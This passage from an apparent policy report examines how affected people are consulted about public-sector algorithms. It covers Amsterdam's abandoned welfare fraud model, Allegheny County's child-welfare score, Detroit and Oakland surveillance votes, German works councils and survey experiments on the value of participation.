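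**Do the agency and community members want the tool to achieve different things?** The office wants to catch unlawful claims. Former applicants might prefer software that finds people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied, or a shorter form and no software. Staff can only guess what former applicants want, so the facilitator should list the question as an unfinished task and ask former applicants before the city signs a contract.

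With these answers, the group might recommend that caseworkers spend six months phoning applicants about missing documents before the city considers software again. If the needless investigations fell from 300 to 150, the software would have to bring the number below 150.

### What the law requires on consultation

Many organisations must complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's likely effects and how the operator will limit any harm. Affected people could influence the decision through this assessment, but the main laws do little to guarantee that anyone consults them.

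| Rule | Who must do an assessment, and when | Duty to consult affected people | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments, before a system goes into operation | No general duty, but the questionnaire asks about consultation | To systems developed or bought since 1 April 2020 |
| Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law | Organisations planning to use personal data in a way likely to create a high risk, before they start | They must seek the views of the people whose data they will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate" | Since 25 May 2018 |
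| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system | None | From 2 August 2026 in the original Act; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |

Canada's guidance asks departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so consultation could begin early. However, departments get credit for consulting people whatever those people advise. The questionnaire adds up a system's risks and assigns it to one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Departments also earn points for reducing risk, including some for consultation, and those with at least 80 per cent of the available points get a 15 per cent reduction in their risk score. This would lower a score of 55 per cent to about 47 per cent,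 moving the system from the third level to the second. A department could consult a group that opposed the system and count the meeting towards a lower risk level, which is close to what Pandey and Saxena mean by the legibility trap.

The GDPR has the strongest wording of the three, but it leaves the organisation to judge when consultation is appropriate and lets it protect commercial or public interests and the security of its data. Guidance from European data protection authorities adds that an organisation should record its reasons if it does not seek people's views, or if it decides against them. The rules also favour early consultation, because training a model on old case files is itself a use of personal data. If that use is likely to create a high risk, a city should do the assessment before its developers start training.

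Under Article 27, an operator must identify the groups its system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the authority that supervises the market for AI systems. It can do this without speaking to anyone in those groups. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that operators could involve representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society organisations, but does not require it. The Commission's proposal would delay the rules for high-risk uses such as public benefits until 2 December 2027 at the latest. If the rules took effect on that date, a city could launch a benefits model in early 2027 without doing this assessment.

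None of these rules gives the people consulted a veto.

### Amsterdam's Slimme Check

For Slimme Check ("smart check"), the welfare system mentioned at the start of the report, Amsterdam did more than these rules require. The Algorithm Register lists assessments of the system's effects on data protection and human rights, and the city also consulted a body that included benefit recipients.

Amsterdam began designing the system in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications were finding no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a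 year and thought the system could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Developers chose a type of model that lets staff see which data produced each score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

In late 2021, the team presented the system to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's account, lists three main concerns:

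- The model used year of birth and other variables that could discriminate.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The team reduced the number of variables and removed age, but continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. The Participation Council then stopped taking part. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said, "We distrusted it from the start." Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group.

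### How the city defined bias

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The result depended on how one measured bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
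| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the fourth. On that last measure, a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Welfare applicants could reasonably have expected a say in this choice about values, but the Participation Council had withdrawn by the time of the test.

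The team then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases, depending on the applicant's nationality and whether the case had merited investigation. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, were at an even greater disadvantage.

City councillors learned about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. The city had consulted representatives of benefit recipients more than a year before it told the elected council.

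### Two accounts of the pilot

The software screened nearly 1,600 live applications during the pilot. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the live screening took place between June and August. The two accounts disagree more seriously about the results.

| | City's account | Joint investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right applications | The model seemed to perform better than the old method | Little or no improvement on caseworkers |
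| Needless investigations | Fewer false positives | More investigations, with almost the same success rate |
| Bias | Inconclusive | The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants |

If an office opens more investigations and the same proportion find nothing, more people go through needless ones. The two accounts of false positives therefore cannot both be right unless they compare the pilot with different periods or use different measures. Lighthouse Reports explains that the software replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could not compare the two methods directly during the pilot. (The Pulitzer Center's version mentions a person reviewing each application at the same time, but the register describes staff checking applications after the software had labelled them.)

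The investigation is stronger evidence on performance than the city's account, which contains no figures, because Lighthouse Reports published its data and code. The investigation still depended on the city, which ran the tests on the applicants' records and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The software led to excess investigations because more than half of the cases used to train it had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have reduced the excess by raising the score at which the software flagged an application.

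Bias was harder to fix, since the model now disadvantaged different groups from those in the first test. The two accounts disagree less on this point than they seem to, because a 22 per cent difference in a small pilot can be inconclusive. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the software wrongly flagged 120 of the 800 men, or 15 per cent. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it wrongly flagged about 146 of them, or 18.3 per cent. The difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so it could be due to chance, and the city could neither show nor rule out that the model discriminated against women.

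### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended that it stop using the model. He argued that the software would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

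The evaluation went to a city council committee in February 2024. The city's account misdates this to February 2023, before the pilot had begun. After a technical briefing in March, the council agreed on 17 April 2024 to end the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's methodology page also gives November 2023. The city estimated its costs at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

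Perhaps no system could meet the alderman's standard. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. When Amsterdam tested its existing process, it found that its caseworkers did not meet the standard either. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the pilot software had been. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was itself "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so.

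Those deciding whether to build a system should therefore compare it with present practice and with other ways to spend the money. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should have dealt with reporting requirements, officials' distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more people to contact residents personally. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were missing out on benefits.

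### What the Participation Council's advice changed

The advice clearly changed the model, since according to both accounts it led to the removal of variables. The city also reports that the team took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but does not explain how. Removing variables was not enough to make the model fair. The pilot version did not use age, gender or nationality, yet it produced unequal results by gender and nationality, probably because other data were correlated with those characteristics.

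There is much less evidence that the advice helped end the project. The pilot began about a year after the Participation Council had told the city to stop, and the alderman acted only after the pilot's results and de Zwart's recommendation. According to the city's account, city councillors' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, but they could have reached the same conclusion from the pilot alone. The earlier opposition may have made them more cautious, but neither account contains evidence of this. By the request test, the city met the demand to remove age, but it took 20 months to meet the demand to stop and did so for its own reasons.

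The legibility trap explains only part of this. As Pandey and Saxena would predict, the team could turn the objection to age into a technical task, but not the objection to the whole project. Yet the city recorded the Participation Council's advice to stop and published it in plain language. The Council's difficulty was that its advice was not binding.

The Participation Council correctly warned of discrimination, although its example was age and the pilot's results raised concerns about gender and nationality. The pilot did not resolve another of the council's objections, that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Even a perfectly fair model would have scored everyone, so the city could have decided in March 2022, before testing the software on any live applications, whether doing so was proportionate.

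## Who has the power to refuse a system

Amsterdam's Participation Council could tell the city to stop but could not force it to. Most organisers of participation do not ask whether a system should exist. But in a few places, the law gives people outside management more leverage. Police in Oakland, California, need the city council's approval for surveillance tools, and the council must first consider a citizen commission's advice. In Germany, employees' representatives can block some workplace software until the employer agrees terms with them.

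### How often participants can say no

Delgado and colleagues, who found mostly consultation in their 80 papers, also recorded what each project let participants influence.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the model, such as the features it uses | 8 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
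| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part. Sixty-eight projects asked participants about their preferences or values, and 57 of these consulted them only once.

The zero in the table partly reflects how the researchers chose papers. They looked for accounts of designing an AI system, and a team whose participants had persuaded it not to use AI would probably not have written such an account. The 12 interviews are better evidence. Interviewees from universities, companies and government said that participants could often discuss only how to use AI, not whether to use it. One felt "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course. Another defended two-hour sessions as "better than nothing".

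Mushkani's 2026 collection of 131 projects does not show that participants have gained power since 2023, although its figures look more encouraging. It classes 39 projects as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as public consultation. The collection leaves out the weakest cases and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, whereas Delgado's group searched computing conferences. These differences could explain the whole contrast. To find out whether the pattern has changed, researchers would have to repeat the earlier search and classification on newer papers.

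A project can be "community-led" without giving the community power to refuse someone else's system. Speakers of an Indigenous language who build their own translation tool can decide what it does and who may use their data. But when a county scores a family for risk, the family needs influence over software that belongs to the county. Only three of Mushkani's projects are labeled "co-governance", which suggests shared control.

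Even without a formal right to refuse a system, an organisation can often decline to use it, an option that the people the system assesses do not have. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, interviewed five researchers who had worked on participatory projects. Three said that non-profit partners were no longer using the algorithms after the researchers handed them over. In one project, a non-profit benefited from the research but chose not to use the algorithm in its daily work.

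### Three American cases

Pandey and Saxena compare three places where public bodies adopted contested systems.

| | Allegheny County | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Risk score for child maltreatment | Police facial recognition | Police surveillance tools, including licence-plate readers |
| Main participants | Staff and other professionals | Residents and campaigners at public hearings | A citizen commission, and residents at public hearings |
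| Who could refuse | The county | The city council, but only after police had signed the first contract | The city council, after considering the commission's advice |
| Result | The county introduced the score in 2016 | The council renewed the contract in 2020 | The council has followed some of the commission's advice and rejected some |

### Families and professionals in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected child maltreatment to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the family a risk score. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate the report ("screen it in").

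The county says that community engagement was a priority and reports six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation lists caseworkers, supervisors, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as contributors. Pandey and Saxena found no record that families whose data the tool uses took part. Advocacy groups may have spoken for some of these families, but they could not consent on the families' behalf.

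The recorded discussion was also narrow. People at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. This reply addressed privacy but did not explain why parents' past use of public services should count against them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-welfare call screening, raises the same concern that a tool using such records could disadvantage people who have sought the government's help.

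In separate research published in 2019, Brown and colleagues studied the views of affected families. Pandey and Saxena cite this work for the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, an objection they could not find in the county's documents. But two of Brown's co-authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped write the 2017 report on how the county's models were developed. So at least some of the people behind the tool knew of the objection by 2019, three years after the tool's launch.

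Families might not have rejected every use of the software. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses. A parent could, for example, welcome software that identifies families who need childcare but oppose software that helps decide whom to investigate, and a single vote for or against "the algorithm" would not let that parent express both views.

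Staff could not reject the tool, but they could disregard its score in individual cases. Cheng and colleagues (2022), as reported by Pandey and Saxena, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children. Workers reduced the gap to 9 per cent by considering each family's wider circumstances and allowing for the model's limitations. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) similarly credits workers with overriding mistaken recommendations.

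This finding supports using the score only as advice, because acting on it without review would have widened the gap. It does not show whether the county should have a score at all. Answering that would require comparing workers who see the score with workers who do not.

### Detroit's vote on facial recognition

In 2017, without public input or the city council's approval, Detroit's police contracted DataWorks Plus to add facial recognition to Project Green Light, a police camera programme. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the technology at council hearings. Before the council voted on the contract that September, the campaigner Tawana Petty said that police were using racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it.

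The council renewed the contract. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that this treated Petty's charge of racial injustice as a mere preference to be weighed against other people's. Weighing residents' competing demands is part of a councillor's job, but a victim's wish for an effective tool does not answer the charge that this tool is biased. Tate could have disputed the evidence of bias or explained why the benefits justified the risk.

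The timing also favoured renewal. Police had been using the technology for about three years, so refusing would have meant taking it away from them, whereas in 2017 the council would only have had to turn down a proposal.

The campaign did change the rules for later systems. In 2021 the council responded to years of protest with an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology. But police may proceed without approval in emergencies ("exigent circumstances"), and the ordinance lets them decide what counts as one. Petty warned that repeated extensions could defeat the ordinance's purpose.

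The ordinance lets the organisation that wants the technology decide when the council's power to refuse applies. Some exception is reasonable, since police searching for a kidnapped child cannot wait for a hearing. But the council could have defined an emergency itself and made each exception expire after a few days unless the council voted to extend it.

### Oakland's privacy commission

In 2013 Oakland planned a surveillance hub that would combine licence-plate readers, gunfire detection, facial recognition and more than 700 cameras, some of them in schools and public housing. After protests, the council limited the hub to the port and airport. In January 2016 the council created a nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes the commission's early years.

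Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council may approve a tool only after considering the commission's recommendation. It must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected. City departments must report each year on the tools they use, and anyone may sue to enforce the ordinance.

Pandey and Saxena say that Oakland has a "binding no", but the council holds that power, not the commission. The law requires consultation with the commission, but its advice is not binding. Because officials keep the right to decide, the commission is close to what Arnstein called placation, although few advisory committees have such strong legal support.

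Even with that support, the commission did not always get the information it needed. Its chair, Brian Hofer, had been asking since 2019 for records of how police used licence-plate readers. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years because police had not produced the required annual audits. A council committee instead told the police to supply the missing documents.

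In August the police delivered reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that they had completed no audits for the three years before. According to Hofer, the reports showed that the FBI had more access to scans than the department's policy allowed. The police also acknowledged keeping scans for two years, although their policy limit was six months.

Hofer sued the city that September, as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) quotes the commission's duty to provide "advice and technical assistance", a duty that the missing records made difficult to fulfil. Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, did not think departments were deliberately obstructing the commission. He blamed missteps and misunderstandings about what they had to submit and when.

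Even with willing departments, the commissioners would have struggled to check what they were told. They were volunteers with day jobs, and they had no lawyer or investigator. Seattle's privacy office had a staff of 18, three of whom worked full-time on the city's surveillance ordinance. Hofer came to believe that Oakland's model could not work without an inspector general with access to the data. A veto would not have solved this problem, because the commission would still have had to rely on whatever the police chose to provide.

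### A rejected contract that nobody signed

In October 2025, police wanted a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, a company that supplies licence-plate cameras. The commission voted 4–2 to advise against it because of concerns about data sharing and the company, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The next month, more than 100 people signed up to speak at a council committee, the vast majority of them against the contract. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reported that the committee's 2–2 split would keep the proposal from reaching the full council.

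The contract reached the full council anyway, which approved it 7–1 in December, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. The city already used about 300 of these cameras, and police wanted 40 more.

Eight months later, Oakland still had not signed the Flock contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter says that police confirmed this but that nobody seems to know why. The extra cameras had not arrived, and the reporter thought police were probably still using the existing ones through an agreement with the state highway patrol. Opponents had therefore avoided the expansion, at least for a time, but nobody could say whether they had caused the delay.

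One theory is that the city was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit. In November 2025 Secure Justice had asked a court to stop Oakland from using its licence-plate readers, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). If so, opponents gained more from being able to sue than from the commission's vote.

The ordinance did at least reveal how much data the cameras collect. The police report for 2025 lists about 638 million licence plate captures, a figure residents and councillors can use in debating a limit, even if they cannot agree on one.

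Other cities have refused the same supplier. *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (Gokhale, 2025) reports that Mountain View voted to end its contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to access its camera data without the police department's knowledge. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) describes a wider movement against the company. Elected officials can refuse surveillance technology, and Mountain View's had the kind of evidence that Oakland's commission had spent years requesting when they did so.

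A city that must consult a commission also has to keep its seats filled, and Oakland's commission was short of members. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June listed five commissioners for its nine seats. Five is the quorum, so one absence would have left the commission unable to vote. The commission listed a sixth member in July.

### What official records leave out

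Pandey and Saxena think that these cases share a cause, the legibility trap. They argue that it occurs wherever three conditions hold:

1. An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded.
2. It chooses the categories for that record before anyone speaks.
3. Demands not to deploy a system, and objections to its whole purpose, do not fit those categories.

On this account, a more skilful facilitator would make little difference. Its clearest example is Allegheny County's statement about the six meetings it held, which records that the meetings took place but not what anyone said or what the county did in response.

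To test the argument, the two researchers read eight documents on Allegheny County, seven on Detroit and seven on Oakland. For each, they noted whose voice appeared, how the writers described the public's input and the agency's decision, and where the public's views appeared. They also looked for claims that community groups had made elsewhere but that were missing from the official document. Both coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not report how often they had agreed before discussion, which matters because deciding what is missing from a document takes a good deal of judgement.

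The study uses three cases chosen to differ from one another. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but it cannot show how common the mechanism is. The agency went ahead with a system in all three cases, so the study was unlikely to find early refusals that worked.

Documents also miss private influence. A councillor might change position after a phone call, or police might ask for fewer cameras because they expect a fight, and neither would necessarily appear in the record. A consultation could also appear from the documents to have influenced a change that officials had already decided to make. Interviews with officials and participants would help, though both groups have reasons to exaggerate their own part.

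The argument best fits Allegheny County, where the documents leave out the families and their main objection. It fits Oakland and Detroit less well, because people's refusals there were recorded. Oakland's commission formally recommended suspending the licence-plate readers in 2021 and rejecting the Flock contract in 2025. The city's website also preserves a comment in which a resident asked why the council was ignoring "serious and documented risks". Pandey and Saxena's evidence for how Detroit's council treated Petty's testimony is a report by the radio station WDET, not an official record. That report includes her objection, which everyone at the meeting could hear.

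Officials in these two cities voted yes even though they knew people wanted them to vote no. Better records would not have changed who made the decision. Pandey and Saxena's account of the cause is less convincing than their practical conclusion, which is that people need authority that exists before the consultation starts and does not depend on the agency's goodwill. They credit Oakland's partial success to a legal power to refuse, a reviewing body outside the police, a duty on the city to justify each tool, and yearly reports.

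Records can still help if they include requests that failed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to changes in a system or its governance, and defines participation as influence that someone can trace to such a change. Under that definition, a demand not to deploy a system might be missing from the ledger because the operator ignored it. A separate list of rejected requests, showing who rejected each one and why, would let outsiders apply the request test to refusals as well as to adjustments.

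### German works councils

German employees have a stronger right than Oakland's commissioners. In private companies, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination, or joint decision, over the introduction and use of technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

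An employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing much ordinary office software, including many AI tools. If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can turn to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. The works council can block a system until it has negotiated terms or the board has ruled, but it has no permanent veto.

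Since 2021, the Act has also entitled a works council to call in an expert at the employer's expense when the council has to assess AI. Oakland's commissioners would have benefited from such a right, because they had to rely on what city staff told them.

A Hamburg case shows a limit on a works council's power to block a system. A company allowed its employees to use ChatGPT for work through a web browser, using accounts they opened themselves, and issued guidelines on its use. The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop this, and in January 2024 the court refused. The employer could not see the data that ChatGPT's developer collected, so it could not use the tool to monitor staff. The guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which the court held was for the employer to decide. The result might have been different if the company had supplied the accounts and could have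 read employees' conversations.

The law thus strongly protects workers against surveillance by their employer, but it only incidentally lets works councils refuse AI. A works council that objects to a tool because it makes mistakes or treats customers badly has much weaker legal grounds for refusing it.

Employees' interests can also conflict with those of the people a system assesses. Suppose a German company processed welfare applications, and its software logged how often each caseworker rejected the label "investigate". The works council could block the software until the company agreed not to look at individual logs. That would protect caseworkers from pressure to follow the software. But applicants would want someone to notice if some caseworkers approved every label without reading the file, and the agreement could hide this. A better agreement might let an independent auditor see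 the logs but forbid the company to use them in appraisals. Applicants would have no part in negotiating either agreement.

### Consultation as cover for a decision

Some critics think that participation without authority can be worse than none. Sloane and colleagues' *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) warns of "participation washing", in which, as Kim and colleagues summarise it, designers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. Pandey and Saxena cite Birhane and colleagues' *Power to the People?* (2022) among works that document how participation can legitimise decisions that communities never had the power to contest. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls this a persistent concern.

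This can happen even when an organisation acts in good faith. Staff who invite comments only after signing a contract can make a few changes and truthfully report that they consulted the public. A councillor who reads the report may then assume that the public accepted the system, although nobody asked people whether they did.

Citizens are more likely to be excluded when public bodies contract with private suppliers. *Participation in Privatised Digital Systems* (Almada and Lopes, 2024) examines digital public services in education, border control and justice, and reports that arrangements between public bodies and suppliers rarely, if ever, mention participation. None of the cases involved a substantial effort to include citizens in deciding whether to hand a service to a private company. Almada and Lopes call this exclusion a political choice, because the decision requires no technical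 knowledge. If the contract doesn't require participation, the supplier can decide whether to consult citizens.

The charge is hard to prove because it depends on what an organisation meant to do and how others understood it. Allegheny County's documents support part of it, because the county cited meetings with professionals as evidence of community engagement. Detroit's hearings are a poor example of participation used as cover, since anyone who followed them knew that the opponents had lost. Because that defeat was public, voters could at least hold the council responsible.

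Before agreeing to take part, people can ask whether the operator has already signed a contract, whether "no system" is one of the options, and what finding would make the operator stop. If the answers are unsatisfactory, they can refuse to take part, as Amsterdam's Participation Council eventually did, but they then lose whatever influence they had over the details.

### Objections to giving participants a veto

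Many people who dislike empty consultation would still not give participants a veto. They think elected representatives should decide, because voters can remove them. In 2021, for example, most members of Oakland's commission, including a manager at Facebook and a former chief technology officer of San Francisco, had professional experience with privacy or technology. They were well qualified to review a surveillance contract, but residents had not elected them to set the city's policy on crime.

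This is a good objection to giving a commission the last word, but it doesn't justify the Detroit police buying facial recognition in 2017 without asking the council. Elections also don't protect small groups very well. Few families are under investigation, and many voters will never encounter the system that scores those families.

A compromise would let a commission's refusal stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to overrule it. Oakland's Flock contract, approved 7–1, would still have passed. The rule would matter when a council was closely divided, and it would give a department more reason to satisfy the commission before the vote.

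Another objection is that a veto can leave bad human decisions in place. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. If campaigners had blocked the tool because they feared racial bias, more low-risk Black children might have gone through needless investigations. The result may not hold for agencies with different families or differently trained workers.

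This is consistent with the finding from Allegheny County that workers reduced the algorithm's disparities. The experiment compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't, whereas Cheng's group compared workers who had a score with the score alone. Both results support letting a person see the score and disagree with it. A body with the power to refuse should therefore be able to approve one degree of delegation and reject another.

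Finally, even non-binding advice can change a system. Since 2006, Oakland's police had used devices that locate phones by imitating mobile phone masts. The police first described the devices in public at the commission's second meeting, in 2016. The commission drafted a policy that required a warrant and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, ICE, which the council later ended.

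Oakland's council followed the commission's advice on phone-tracking devices, which let police keep their equipment under stricter rules. It rejected the commission's later advice on licence-plate readers, which would have taken equipment away or denied police more of it. Pandey and Saxena would expect both decisions. But the council has sometimes been willing to refuse a technology outright, as in 2019, when Oakland became the third American city to ban facial recognition software.

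## Whether people value a say, and what it does to their trust

Oakland's privacy commissioners worked unpaid to influence the city's surveillance. Most people never do anything similar, even if they say in surveys that the public should be involved. Researchers measure how much people value a say by asking what they would give up for it. Other experiments test whether having a say changes how people judge a system. Someone who would give up nothing for a say might still trust a system more after getting one.

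### What Germans would trade for a say

People readily express support for participation when nothing is required of them. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), 65 per cent of respondents were concerned that the public would have too little involvement in creating government algorithms, but only 8 per cent said they knew such algorithms were in use.

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) uses a conjoint experiment to measure how much people value involvement. In this market research method, people choose between products, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Here the product was software that predicts where burglaries will happen, so that police can decide where to send officers.

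| Feature | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None | Stakeholders give their opinions | Stakeholders are asked to consent |
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how the system works | The police also know in general how it works | Independent experts test it thoroughly |
| Burglaries correctly predicted, out of 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Yearly cost per household | €6 | €12 | €18 |

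Each respondent made ten choices between two versions of the software, and could always choose no software instead. About 600 people took part in the first study. The second recruited 2,661 people and added software that predicts skin cancer. The samples reflected the German population in gender, age and region.

A simplified example shows how the choices reveal a trade-off. Suppose 100 people choose between two versions that differ only in transparency, and 66 pick the transparent one. Another 100 choose between two opaque versions, one of which predicts 15 burglaries in 100 and the other 10, and 68 pick the more effective one. The statistical model converts each split into a difference in utility by taking the logarithm of the odds:

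value of transparency = ln(66/34) ≈ 0.66

value of 5 more burglaries predicted = ln(68/32) ≈ 0.75, or 0.15 each

Transparency is therefore worth about 4.4 extra burglaries predicted in every 100 (0.66 / 0.15), although nobody answered a question about that trade-off.

The real estimates were similar. In the first study, each additional percentage point of effectiveness added about 0.15 to utility, and letting the police understand the system was worth about 4.5 percentage points of effectiveness. In the second, transparency was worth about 4 points when the software detected 5 to 15 per cent of cases and more than 6 points when it detected 85 to 95 per cent. Stakeholder involvement also made people more likely to choose a system, but it was worth less than transparency. Respondents did not value consent, the kind of power that Oakland's commission lacks, detectably more than a chance to give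 an opinion.

König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness. But a gain of 4.5 points is not obviously small when the weakest system predicts only 5 burglaries in 100, because it nearly doubles that number. The trade-off is also an average. With the example's figures, people choosing between an opaque system that predicts 15 burglaries and a transparent one that predicts 10 would split 52 to 48.

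The exchange rate may also depend on which numbers respondents saw. Those who saw detection rates of 5 to 15 per cent were no more inclined to reject the software than those who saw 85 to 95 per cent. Telling people that a human expert predicted only 2.1 per cent of burglaries made no difference either. Respondents seem to have compared the figures with each other instead of asking what each would mean for their town. If the options had been 5, 6 and 7 per cent, one percentage point might have looked like a larger gain.

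A more serious limitation is that "effectiveness" meant only the share of real cases the software detects. The researchers left out false alarms to keep the choices simple, but a system can detect more cases just by flagging more people or places. The welfare office could catch every unlawful claim by investigating all 5,000 applicants. Respondents who knew how many needless investigations came with each extra detection might have given up less for better detection.

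### A say in one's own case

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, tested a wider range of features in a later experiment. They showed 1,213 US adults five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random in nine respects, and participants judged whether each was acceptable, fair and efficient. Accuracy mattered most for judgements of efficiency, and the policy area mattered most for fairness and acceptability. People were also more accepting if the government would notify those affected, explain decisions, offer a hearing and keep a person involved.

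This does not directly contradict the German result, because people can find an accurate but opaque system less acceptable and still choose it over a weaker one. But it suggests the German experiment left out the kinds of say people care about most. Haim and Yogev also expected stakeholder engagement to increase support, but their abstract does not list it among the features people preferred. Unlike a hearing, which lets people influence decisions about themselves, stakeholder involvement usually gives somebody else influence over the design.

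*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), a study by Google and the research company Ipsos, reports on three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI could apply rigid criteria well but could not make subjective or morally complex judgements. The researchers thought people would lose the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system, for which they coined the term "negotiability". For example, a welfare applicant whose papers burned in a fire would need a caseworker who can accept other evidence, even if she had sat on a panel that helped design the system.

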